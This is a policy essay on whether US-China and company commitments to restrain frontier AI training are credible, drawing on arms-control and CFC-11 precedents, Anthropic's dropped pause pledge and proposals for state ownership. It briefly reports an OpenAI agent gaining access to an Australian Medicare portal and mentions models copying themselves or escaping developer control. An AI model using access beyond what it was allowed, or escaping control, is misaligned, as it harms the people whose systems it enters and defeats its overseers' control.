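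The two leaders also spoke about AI very differently in Shenzhen, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reports in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control. He committed China to nothing specific, so his words are weak evidence that he would accept a limit on Chinese developers.

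Bessent later said the presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions. No written statement after the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement. The agreement also concerns what armies do, which both governments already control, and places no limits on commercial developers.

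American politics could change faster than Trump's position. The Republicans lost ground in the November midterm elections, and VOA quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative who wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. But a treaty would need 67 votes in the Senate, and one representative's demand is little evidence of that much support.

### Could governments lose the power to restrain AI?

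A government that is unwilling to act today might change its mind after an accident. In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Peter Barnett of MIRI warns that it may be too late by then. Using MIRI's draft treaty as his model of restraint, he lists 15 developments that could make such a treaty harder or impossible, and rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

| Barnett's rating | Developments |
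|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | More efficient training methods; new kinds of AI that need much less computation; the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; the release of models that can run and copy themselves without people |
| Difficult to reverse | Chips that governments can't track; more widespread chip manufacturing; training across many small sites; failed limits on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
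| Reversible | Tampering with chip monitoring; company influence; states' refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

Barnett's main reason for acting early is that training a model is easier to control than using it. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. Once a developer has trained a dangerous model, nobody can prove that every copy is gone, because ordinary training makes many copies of the weights, and those of the largest open models fit into about one terabyte.

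More efficient training would eventually let small groups build dangerous models. Suppose training such a model takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. The 16 unmonitored H100s that MIRI's draft allows can do about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, one five-hundredth of that. Barnett cites estimates that better methods reduce the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest rate, it would take nearly six years of progress before those 16 chips could train the model in a year. At the fastest rate, it would take about 18 months.

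The wide range supports Barnett's claim that nobody knows where the point of no return is. It also means he can't say how quickly the window is closing. The pace is even harder to judge because his definition of a catastrophically dangerous model includes models that someone could modify to help build a dangerous one. A pessimist could argue that developers have already trained such a model.

Barnett also wants governments to be confident that nobody anywhere is training a forbidden model. He accepts that many of his measures matter less if governments settle for less certainty. A treaty that licensed the ten leading developers could still do some good even if thousands of smuggled chips were unaccounted for.

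Delay may also increase governments' will to act while it reduces their power. Suppose that after an accident, the chance that a government wants to enforce a limit rose from 0.3 to 0.8, while the chance that it is able to do so fell from 0.9 to 0.6. The chance of both, taken as their product, would still rise from 0.27 to 0.48. A promise of restraint could therefore become more credible even as restraint becomes harder, though this would help little if the accident were the catastrophe that people wanted to prevent.

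Private ownership matters less to Barnett's argument than the subtitle's warning to governments might suggest. He thinks companies will grow richer and lobby against restraint, but that their influence can be reversed. He considers other developments almost impossible to reverse, and those would be just as hard to reverse if a government laboratory caused them.

His recommendations are worth following even for people who doubt his timing. He wants governments to track chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated, develop monitoring devices, require developers to report capabilities and incidents, and exchange information with rivals. He also suggests selling fewer chips to small buyers and giving them cloud access instead. This would make chips easier to find, but it would also make the largest cloud companies richer and better able to lobby.

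### Who knows about a breach first?

OpenAI was late in notifying Australia that one of its agents had gained access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The company knew about the incident before the Australian government did, and officials could hardly investigate or complain to Washington until someone told them. OpenAI did give notice, so the case is evidence of slow disclosure rather than permanent concealment.

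The planned warning channel between Washington and Beijing would have the same weakness, because a government can't pass on a warning it hasn't received. Legislators can reduce the delay by setting a deadline for companies to report incidents. European data protection law generally gives them 72 hours to report a leak of personal data to the regulator. But a deadline works only if the company has noticed the incident, and a company that is deliberately breaking a treaty limit won't report it. Governments would need inspections to find such violations.

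Private ownership may still make some breaches easier to discover. A company that spends billions of dollars on a data centre has to explain the cost to investors. Its customers, and foreign governments posing as customers, can test the models it sells. Its researchers often move to competitors and take their knowledge with them. Barnett points out that relatively few people can advance frontier AI, so others might notice if a government recruited many of them into a secret programme.

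States have kept some very large programmes secret. The Soviet Union joined the treaty banning biological weapons and then built a secret programme to develop them, which employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments did not learn its true scale until a senior scientist defected in 1989.

But companies can keep secrets too. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests, and outside researchers and American regulators didn't expose the cheating until 2015, even though anyone could buy the cars. OpenAI used to require departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused could lose their shares. It stopped after the practice was publicised in 2024. A developer could also keep its most capable model for its own research, and then no customers could test the model.

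A large private developer probably can't hide a forbidden training run for as long as a military laboratory could, but it might hide one long enough to finish. The difference could still matter to a treaty. If inspectors noticed 70 percent of breaches and employees revealed two-thirds of the rest, the chance of detection would rise to 90 percent, enough for China to join in the original example. Employees would need legal protection to come forward, and Chinese employees would take a much greater risk than American ones. Openness inside companies would therefore add more credibility to Washington's promise than to Beijing's.

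## Do companies break restraint for different reasons than states?

When inspectors or employees expose a breach of an agreement, the right response from other governments depends on the motive. A company usually breaks a limit for commercial gain (profit-driven defection), while a state may break one because it fears a rival state or hopes to dominate it (security-driven defection). The terms describe motives, so a state that cheats to help its exporters is also a profit-driven defector.

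Penalties discourage companies from breaking limits for profit by making cheating likely to lose them money. Binding every competitor to the same rule also helps, because honest companies then don't lose customers to dishonest ones. A state that fears for its safety needs mutual assurance, meaning good evidence that its rival is also keeping the limit and enough warning to respond if the rival stops.

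### What it takes to deter a company

Suppose a company with an annual turnover of $20 billion is considering a secret training run worth $500 million to it. If regulators found out, the company would keep the gain but pay a fine of $600 million. That is 3 percent of its turnover, the most that the EU's AI Act allows for developers of general-purpose models.

The $600 million fine is larger than the $500 million gain, but the company pays only if regulators catch it. The expected fine is $600 million times the chance of being caught, so it exceeds the gain only when that chance is above about 83 percent. Inspectors would find that rate hard to reach when a company is trying to hide something.

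If the company would instead lose a licence worth a year's turnover, the expected penalty is *p* × $20 billion, and a detection chance above 2.5 percent is enough. The table shows some variations.

| Penalty | Chance of detection needed to deter |
|---|---|
| Fine of $600 million, and the company keeps its gain | 83% |
| Fine of $600 million, and the regulator also takes the gain | 45% |
| Loss of a licence worth $20 billion | 2.5% |
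| Loss of a licence worth $4 billion | 12.5% |
| Loss of a licence worth $20 billion, but in only one in ten of the cases regulators detect | 25% |

A year's turnover may overstate the licence's value, because a company that stops selling also avoids some costs. More seriously, the company may doubt that the government would close it down. And if its managers thought the training run would let them dominate the market, they might value it at $30 billion, more than the licence. Officials would then have to stop the run physically, which they can do inside their own country.

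Rules that apply equally to all companies remove a company's fear that its competitors will overtake it with bigger models. But they also raise the reward for cheating, since the only company to exceed the limit might have the best model on the market, so the rules need penalties to deter violations.

### Why the same sum fails for states

A government that fears a rival can't settle the matter with arithmetic like this. Its officials would have to put a price on falling behind in a military technology, and their estimate would rise with their suspicion of the other side. Nor can anyone fine the United States or China as a regulator fines a company. Other countries could impose sanctions, but a government that expected to lose a war without the forbidden weapon would probably accept the sanctions.

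Its choice depends much more on whether it believes the rival's promise, as in the example of China deciding whether to join a limit on training runs. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, describes a model of such a race by researchers from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute. The model has two players and four inputs: the gap in capability between them, the advantage the winner would gain, the harm from losing control of AI, and the uncertainty about whether there is a prize.

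Depending on these inputs, both players pause, both race, or the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up. In a fourth case, which the researchers call Trust, both would prefer to pause but each fears that the other won't. Mutual assurance is most useful here. If both want to race, proof that the other side could be restrained would probably change little.

President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and Treasury Secretary Bessent said of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter". If they mean this literally, the United States is closer to wanting a race than to wanting assurance. But politicians exaggerate in public, and the US government itself may not know how it would react to a credible Chinese offer.

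### Illegal CFC-11

The best-measured case of what looks like profit-driven defection concerns CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol required every country to stop producing it by 2010, and governments reported production close to zero. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) used measurements from remote sites to show that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 slowed by about half after 2012, when it should have been speeding up.

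They estimated that CFC-11 emissions had risen from about 54,000 tonnes a year in 2002–2012 to 67,000 in 2014–2016. The increase was 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, or about 25 percent. Changes in atmospheric circulation might account for up to half the increase, but leaks from old foam could hardly explain the rest, so they suspected unreported new production. In Hawaii, air with more CFC-11 had also begun to contain more of other industrial gases that come largely from eastern Asia.

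Measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan narrowed the search to eastern China. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) found that the region emitted about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012 (plus or minus 3,000), mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The rise in eastern China accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. The researchers could not locate the source of the rest because many regions have no suitable monitoring stations.

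Profit is the most plausible motive for the new CFC-11 emissions, although atmospheric measurements can't confirm it. Journalists and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had reported that Chinese foam manufacturers were still using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives, and cheap foam gave China no military advantage. According to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*, the Chinese authorities had closed some illegal plants, though the 2019 study could not determine which industries were responsible for the emissions.

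Global CFC-11 emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to roughly their level before the increase. Emissions from eastern China were down to about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, according to *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021). The timing suggests that publicity and enforcement worked quickly. But the cheating had gone on for about five years before anyone published evidence of it, and between 90,000 and 725,000 extra tonnes of CFC-11 may remain in foam and other products.

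Scientists found the breach without relying on any company's or government's reports. A secret AI training run puts nothing into the air that a neighbouring country could sample, so governments would need another independent source of evidence, such as chip sales or electricity use.

### Companies that supplied weapons programmes

Several companies have broken export rules to supply foreign weapons programmes. In the 1980s the West German company Imhausen-Chemie provided plans and equipment for a chemical weapons plant at Rabta in Libya, and used a supposed project in Hong Kong as cover. When American officials accused the company, the West German government at first said it had no proof. In 1990 a court sentenced the company's head to five years in prison. West Germany tightened its export laws and made it a crime for Germans to help develop chemical weapons abroad.

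In the early 1980s, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine secretly sold the Soviet Union milling machines for shaping submarine propellers. Kongsberg, an arms manufacturer owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the computer controls. The sales broke the export rules of CoCom, an informal group of the United States and its allies. An employee of a trading company involved in the deal informed CoCom in 1985, but Japanese officials accepted Toshiba Machine's denial until the Americans produced more evidence.

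A Japanese court later fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, then about $16,000, and gave two managers suspended sentences. The first four machines had sold for about $17 million, roughly a thousand times the fine. The U.S. Congress did far more to make the sale unprofitable by banning Toshiba Machine's products for three years and barring its parent company from most federal contracts.

Abdul Qadeer Khan, who led Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, ran a network that sold enrichment equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Some of his suppliers knew what they were doing, including the engineer Gotthard Lerch, whom a German court sentenced to five and a half years in prison in 2008. But a Malaysian company that made centrifuge parts for Libya said it had believed they were for the oil and gas industry, and the Malaysian police accepted this. No penalty can deter a company that doesn't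 know it is helping to break a rule. An AI developer or cloud company could be in the same position if a customer lied about the purpose of a training run.

Khan's network spread its work over several countries, some of which had weak export controls. In 2004 the UN Security Council required all states to pass and enforce laws against such trade. This kind of rule, which applies equally to every state, is suited to preventing defection for profit, although many governments have been slow to carry it out.

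### Iraq's secret enrichment programme

Imhausen wanted money, but its customer was a state that wanted weapons, and such a state can respond to penalties differently. Iraq, for example, had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear sites. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq began a secret programme to enrich uranium, which eventually employed thousands of people. Inspectors learned its true extent only after the Gulf War of 1991.

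After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Security Council imposed an almost complete trade embargo. Iraq's leaders then started a crash programme to build one bomb from reactor fuel that was under IAEA safeguards, hoping to finish before anyone could stop them. The Gulf War ended the attempt. Under the company's calculation, a penalty as large as the embargo should have made Iraq more careful.

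Assurance might not have stopped Iraq either, because Saddam Hussein wanted to dominate the region as well as to deter Israel and Iran. It worked better for Argentina and Brazil, which had both developed enrichment technology outside international safeguards. Their presidents visited each other's secret plants in the late 1980s, and in 1991 the two countries set up a joint agency in which inspectors from each country check the other's facilities. But military rule had ended in both countries by then and relations had improved, so the inspections may have confirmed their trust more than they created it.

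### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic is the clearest example of an AI developer giving up a restraint because of competition. In 2023 it promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 2026). It dropped that promise in February 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the reason for breaking restraint as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research at the frontier. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet. Sofi reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said promises to act alone made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

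Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, and the delay lasts only as long as it believes its lead is significant. The second is when every competitor with a comparable model has strong safeguards and Anthropic's own are not yet as good.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also gave other reasons. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but those tests could not show whether the models were dangerous. The federal government had shown little interest in safety rules. The highest standard for protecting model weights was probably out of reach without help from national security agencies.

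Anthropic had made no agreement with its competitors and changed the policy openly, so this was not strictly defection. But the blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers thought the company had broken its commitments. Anthropic's reasoning is plausible but also convenient, since a pause would have cost the company sales.

Like a state that fears a rival, Anthropic's managers worried that restraint would hand the lead to someone less careful. Congress could remove much of that worry by binding all American developers with one law, but no legislature can bind both the United States and China.

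### The employees' letter and Amodei's essay

Many people inside the companies have since asked for such a solution. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing the automation of AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they asked only for the means to slow down, not for a pause. They wrote that every company and every country was under pressure not to slow down alone, so their concern covers defection by both companies and states.

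Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the letter and set out a plan in an essay on 12 September, "We Must Pace the Frontier". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* summarises its three steps:

1. Each developer lets outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
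3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with China and others.

The evaluators could help limit profit-driven defection by making cheating easier to detect. But thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that developers have not given them full employee-like access, partly to protect intellectual property.

Developers also can't simply agree among themselves to slow down. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* (2026) warns that a court might treat such a deal as an agreement between competitors to restrict output, which American antitrust law forbids. Amodei wants an exemption. Without one, or a law that applies to everybody, a company that agreed with its competitors to slow down would risk prosecution or a lawsuit.

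Amodei's plan does less to reassure states about each other. He wants the United States to restrict China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment while American developers slow down, so that China can't overtake them. That may reassure Washington, but it gives Beijing reason to suspect that the plan would lock in an American lead. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to curb China's AI development. In the Leuven model, as the Indian newspaper describes it, a laggard stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, not when it has fewer chips. Sharing evidence about dangerous incidents with Beijing might therefore do more for an agreement than another export control.

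### Do developers want a rule that binds them all?

If competition is what stops developers from being careful, they should welcome a law that also binds their competitors. Amodei says he does. In September he called for "regulation that targets all US frontier AI companies", as quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. The article argues that he wants such rules because established companies can afford them and newcomers can't.

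Anthropic has since drafted a bill and shared it with members of Congress, which gives a better idea of what the company would accept. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes duties to test models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents. The framework behind the bill would cover only developers of very large models with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual AI research spending. That would exempt most newcomers, which weakens the cartel charge.

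But the government's power to stop a model would be narrow. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge. The bill would also override some state AI laws.

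Amodei went further in a second essay on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that he proposed risk assessments before training, a government power to block unsafe models, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a powerful new model to build its successor. He also wrote that federal law should mostly be a minimum that US states can exceed. The draft bill was early, so his position may have changed since. Companies also commonly ask for more in an essay than in the text of a bill.

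Amodei said Anthropic had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. A company can therefore exercise some restraint while its competitors continue, though six weeks is much less than the "extra year or two" he hoped a general slowdown might gain.

Amodei's proposals contain more detail and clearer limits than those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or xAI, according to Common Dreams. The head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a lobby group, wants one standard for all 50 states, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Uniform rules save companies money whether they are strict or weak. The proposed Frontier AI Act would override state laws for three years, a period that a Utah legislator on the same panel called "a lifetime in AI".

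In September, Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would give developers a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). How companies lobby on the exact blocking power in such bills will be better evidence of what they want than their general support for regulation. The record so far suggests that several developers would accept testing and reporting rules that apply equally to all, but few have backed a specific limit on what they may train. The industry's political donations have gone to both sides.

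### When a state protects its own company

Some breaches combine both motives. A company exceeds a limit for profit, and its government protects the company because it wants the technology to compete with another state. The company may encourage this protection by warning officials that the rival state will win if they enforce the limit.

Khan's network is an extreme example. Khan made money by selling technology he had developed for Pakistan's bomb. He confessed on television in 2004, and President Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him directly. Khan was a national hero and knew a great deal about Pakistan's weapons, so punishing him would have been risky for the government.

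A leading AI developer could count on similar protection. In the earlier calculation, if inspectors have a 50 percent chance of catching the company, a one in twenty chance that officials would then revoke its $20 billion licence is enough to deter it. But the company might still go ahead if it was confident that no president would close the country's best AI developer during a race with China.

If a company breaks the treaty's limits and its home government refuses to act, other governments willing to face retaliation could penalise the company in their own markets, as Congress did to Toshiba. They could also treat the refusal as a breach of the treaty by that government, which would be easier if the treaty made states responsible for what their companies do, as the Outer Space Treaty does for activities in space.

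But penalties would not remove the government's fear. If Washington is protecting a company because it suspects that Chinese developers are cheating, inspections in China may do more to change its mind than a fine on the company. Inspections won't do more than a fine if Washington simply wants to win.

Other states can test which motive explains a breach by giving the government evidence of it and seeing how it responds. Given such evidence, China closed illegal CFC plants, whereas Pakistan pardoned Khan. The test is imperfect because China could easily give up foam manufacturers. Its response to evidence against Alibaba or DeepSeek would show much more about whether it intended to keep an AI treaty.

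## Would state ownership make an AI treaty easier?

If a treaty fails because governments can't or won't restrain the companies that build frontier AI, one option is for governments to take them over. By December 2026 the American government had not taken over any leading developer, but it had become involved in the industry in several other ways. The table lists the main forms of state involvement, from least to most control over training.

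| Form | Control over training | Done by December 2026 | Reported or proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying AI services | A customer's influence | Pentagon contracts with four American developers | More use of commercial AI by security agencies |
| Passive shares | Almost none | US stake in the chipmaker Intel | US stakes in OpenAI, its rivals and Nvidia, and an Indian stake in Sarvam |
| Voting shares and board seats | Some, depending on the size of the holding | None in a leading American developer | Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for a 50% tax paid in shares |
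| Public research programme | Full control of its own models only | Genesis Mission in the US, IndiaAI Mission | |
| Contractor-run project | Government sets the goal and companies do the work | None at the frontier | A Manhattan-style programme, or a partnership with allies |
| Full state ownership | Complete | State developers in the Gulf, behind the frontier | Trump has ruled it out for leading American developers |

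### The Intel stake and the talks with OpenAI

In August 2025 the American government bought 9.9 percent of Intel for $8.9 billion, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*. It paid mostly with grants that Congress had already provided, and became the largest shareholder. But it received no board seat or special right to information, and it promised to vote with the board on most matters. A stake in OpenAI on those terms would do little to make a treaty easier, because officials would still have to ask the company for information about its training runs.

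A government can get more control from one share with special rights than from many ordinary shares. Sen's *Trump Floats Potential US Government Stake in Nvidia?* lists a "golden share" in US Steel among the administration's other holdings. That share lets the president veto decisions such as moving the company's headquarters abroad. A similar share in an AI developer could let the government veto large training runs.

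The talks with OpenAI have been more about money than control. *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report from July that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 percent of its shares. Under the proposal, other American developers would do the same, and the shares would go into a fund modelled on Alaska's oil fund. The talks were at an early stage, and a deal might need an act of Congress.

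President Trump has spoken favorably of the idea in interviews. In June he said that a public partnership with AI companies "would be a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). When asked in October about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). In late November he said he had thought about a stake in Nvidia, but he had not raised it with the company, and Treasury Secretary Bessent was against it (Townhall, 2026, *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It*).

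Sanders wants the government to have a say in how the companies are run. The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake* reports that under his planned bill, the government's shares would come with votes and board seats. Holding half the shares of every large developer would give the government real power over training if it chose to use it, though the bill's stated purpose is to pay dividends to citizens.

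Dividends could make a government less willing to accept a treaty. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, a 5 percent stake was worth $42.6 billion. If a limit on training cut the company's value by 30 percent, the government would lose about $12.8 billion, or roughly 0.2 percent of what it spends in a year. That is too little to decide a national security question, but the loss might still matter to politicians who had promised voters an AI dividend.

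Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, warns that a government that owns part of an AI company may become reluctant to investigate or regulate it. He wants a separate fund to hold the shares, with capped or suspended votes and no influence over what models do. These protections are sensible, but they would also remove almost all the ways a stake could help enforce a treaty.

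Washington has influenced developers without owning shares in them. Ziady reports that government scrutiny held up new models from OpenAI and Anthropic in mid-2026. The government placed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models and lifted them after negotiations. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to partners it had approved.

### Public programmes and task forces

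The Genesis Mission is the closest thing the United States has to a state AI project. President Trump created it by executive order in November 2025 and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy is to combine its supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for AI models that help with scientific research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among 24 organisations that signed agreements to take part. But the mission leaves the companies free to train and sell frontier models as before.

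The "Super Intelligence Force" that Trump announced on 4 October 2026 is a task force that coordinates federal policy and reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). This makes it less of a takeover than it sounds. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says it won't work as a research laboratory. It must first report on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's role within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027. It will also review how companies report breaches and hacks, and suggest improvements under existing powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

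In November the Justice Department announced its own task force to coordinate AI prosecutions. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* says it will also advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". Neither body owns anything or trains models.

Other governments have mostly put in money. India subsidises computing for domestic developers, and Kalash cites reports that it may take a small stake in one of them, Sarvam AI, in return. China set up a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) in 2025, adding to the influence it already has through Party committees and golden shares. Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia own developers outright. Abu Dhabi's state-backed fund MGX also co-led OpenAI's March 2026 funding round, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Administration Reportedly In Talks For U.S. Government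 Stake In OpenAI*. This gives a foreign government a financial interest in America's best-known developer. The American government is still only discussing a stake.

### Plans for a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the American government would be running some kind of project to build superhuman AI by 2027 or 2028. He found it implausible that officials would leave such a technology to a start-up. He thought the companies might join more or less voluntarily, through defence contracts or a joint venture, and didn't expect the government to seize them. His dates haven't passed, so it is too early to say he was wrong.

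Aschenbrenner wanted a state project, but not because it would make a treaty easier. He thought an early safety treaty with China was fanciful, because a country that broke it could gain a decisive advantage within months. He wanted the United States to build a clear lead first and then offer China a deal.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, also saw AI as a race. The first recommendation in its 2024 annual report was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as good as people at every mental task. Congress would fund long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon would give their supplies its highest priority. This is closer to defence procurement than to nationalisation. A government that started such a programme to beat China would be reluctant to slow it down.

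Belfield's 2024 paper, which also proposed the exchange of chips for regulation, has more to offer a treaty. He considers nationalisation very unlikely. Buying the companies at market prices would cost trillions of dollars, and taking them without payment would meet fierce legal and political opposition. (OpenAI's March valuation alone was about 24 times the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's money.)

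He prefers a public-private partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading companies. His model is the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed Martin builds under American leadership, while allied governments share the cost and get different levels of access. The partnership would develop in stages:

1. The governments agree on a pilot project and order the next generation of chips in advance.
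2. The partnership trains one frontier model, with American security agencies guarding the data centre.
3. If that goes well, it builds a larger data centre every year or two.
4. Chipmakers sell their newest chips first, and perhaps only, to the partnership. Companies can join it or work on smaller models.
5. The partnership shares some information with rivals such as China, and might admit inspectors.

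Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. A private project comes first for feasibility and last for legitimacy, security and safety. A national project comes first for security, but last for peacefulness, avoiding a race and resistance to misuse. Adding the ranks with equal weights gives private and national projects 16 each and the allied project 10, where lower is much better. These are one researcher's judgements, and equal weights are arbitrary. Still, Belfield favours a large government role, so it is notable that the ranking doesn't put a purely national project above the companies.

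Belfield sees three advantages for Washington in including allies. They would share the cost, they have resources the United States needs, such as Taiwan's chip factories, and a joint project might be safer and less threatening to rivals. For example, he expects that a rival such as China would be less afraid of a surprise attack. One president could secretly decide to use a national project's AI against China, but would find it hard to get a dozen governments and companies to go along with a secret plan. This is a good argument about surprise attacks, but a joint project would do less to reassure Beijing about American dominance, because it would exclude China and chip restrictions would keep China behind.

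Allies might also doubt how much they would get in return. Belfield himself recalls that Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, and the United States then refused them access to the bomb. His argument about cost is also weaker now. In 2024 he thought that data centres costing hundreds of billions of dollars might be too expensive for almost any company, but the largest American technology companies together now spend on that scale.

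### What a takeover would solve

State ownership deals best with the first two of the four obstacles, legal reach and power to enforce. A government could stop its own project with an order, without passing a licensing law or winning a lawsuit. But it could do this only with projects it owns. If the US government took over OpenAI and agreed to a limit, Google could still exceed it. The government would have to take over every developer, or else regulate those it didn't own or keep chips from them, as Belfield suggests.

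A government that owned its country's AI project would also know much more about it than regulators now know about private ones. In the earlier model of credibility, China would join a limit only if it saw more than a 0.6 chance that Washington would stop a breach, and will, power and knowledge together gave only about 0.5. If the US government ran the only American project, its power and knowledge would both be close to 1, because a breach would be its own decision. The chance would then depend almost entirely on will, and China would join if will stayed at 0.8.

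Suppose, however, that generals came to rely on the project and the chance that Washington wanted to keep the limit fell to 0.65. Suppose also that military secrecy delayed China's response to a breach and raised China's possible loss from 6 to 8. China would then join only if that chance were at least about 0.67, so it would stay out.

The history of nuclear arms control gives some support to the view that state ownership would make a treaty easier. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles of intermediate range. The two governments owned the missiles, so no customers could object. The treaty also let up to 30 Soviet inspectors live beside a rocket plant in Utah run by the company Hercules, and let Americans do the same at a Soviet plant in Votkinsk. But the Soviet government had refused inspections on its territory for most of the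 Cold War, even though it owned everything the inspectors would have seen.

### Lobbying, secrecy and self-regulation

Government ownership is less likely to make a state willing to limit AI. It would remove shareholders who lobby against limits, but it could remove commercial pressure only if the government also stopped selling the models. Norway's Kongsberg, for example, was state-owned and still supplied controls for the machines that the Soviet Union used to make its submarine propellers.

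Government laboratories can lobby as well. In 1978 President Carter was negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests with the Soviet Union and Britain. The directors of Los Alamos and Livermore, the two government-owned laboratories that designed American warheads, told him that the weapons might become unreliable without tests. Carter retreated to seeking a ban of only a few years, and he never concluded a test ban of any length. Harold Agnew, the director of Los Alamos, later took credit for changing Carter's mind.

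An AI project run for national security would probably have similar defenders, and Congress would find them harder to challenge because much of the evidence would be secret. Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, already argues that "the risk of not being first is high" (quoted in Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief*, 2026). He would be unlikely to recommend stopping a project that was ahead.

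Under state ownership, American officials would learn more about American AI, but Chinese officials would probably learn less. They can now test the models that American companies sell and read what the companies tell investors. Belfield writes that the strictest security might involve vetting employees' finances and private lives, limiting their foreign travel, and having them work in windowless rooms without personal phones. He also points out that Cold War secrecy encouraged false alarms, such as the American belief in a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. A rival that can't see into a military project may assume the worst and speed up its own.

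Secrecy would also make it harder for employees to speak out. In July 1945, seventy Manhattan Project scientists signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first announcing terms and giving it a chance to surrender. The Army classified the petition, and it apparently never reached him. The AI employees who called for ways to slow down in July 2026 published their letter, and newspapers around the world could report it. Some employees with security clearances would still report a treaty breach to inspectors or the press, but they would risk prison.

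A state-owned developer may lack an independent regulator, too. The Atomic Energy Commission promoted nuclear power and also regulated it, and by the 1970s critics in Congress thought it was too lenient. In 1974 Congress abolished it and moved regulation of private reactors to a separate agency. The Department of Energy still enforces most nuclear safety rules at its own weapons sites. An AI treaty could require each state to keep its regulator separate from its developer, but both would still answer to a government that wanted the developer to succeed.

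### One international project

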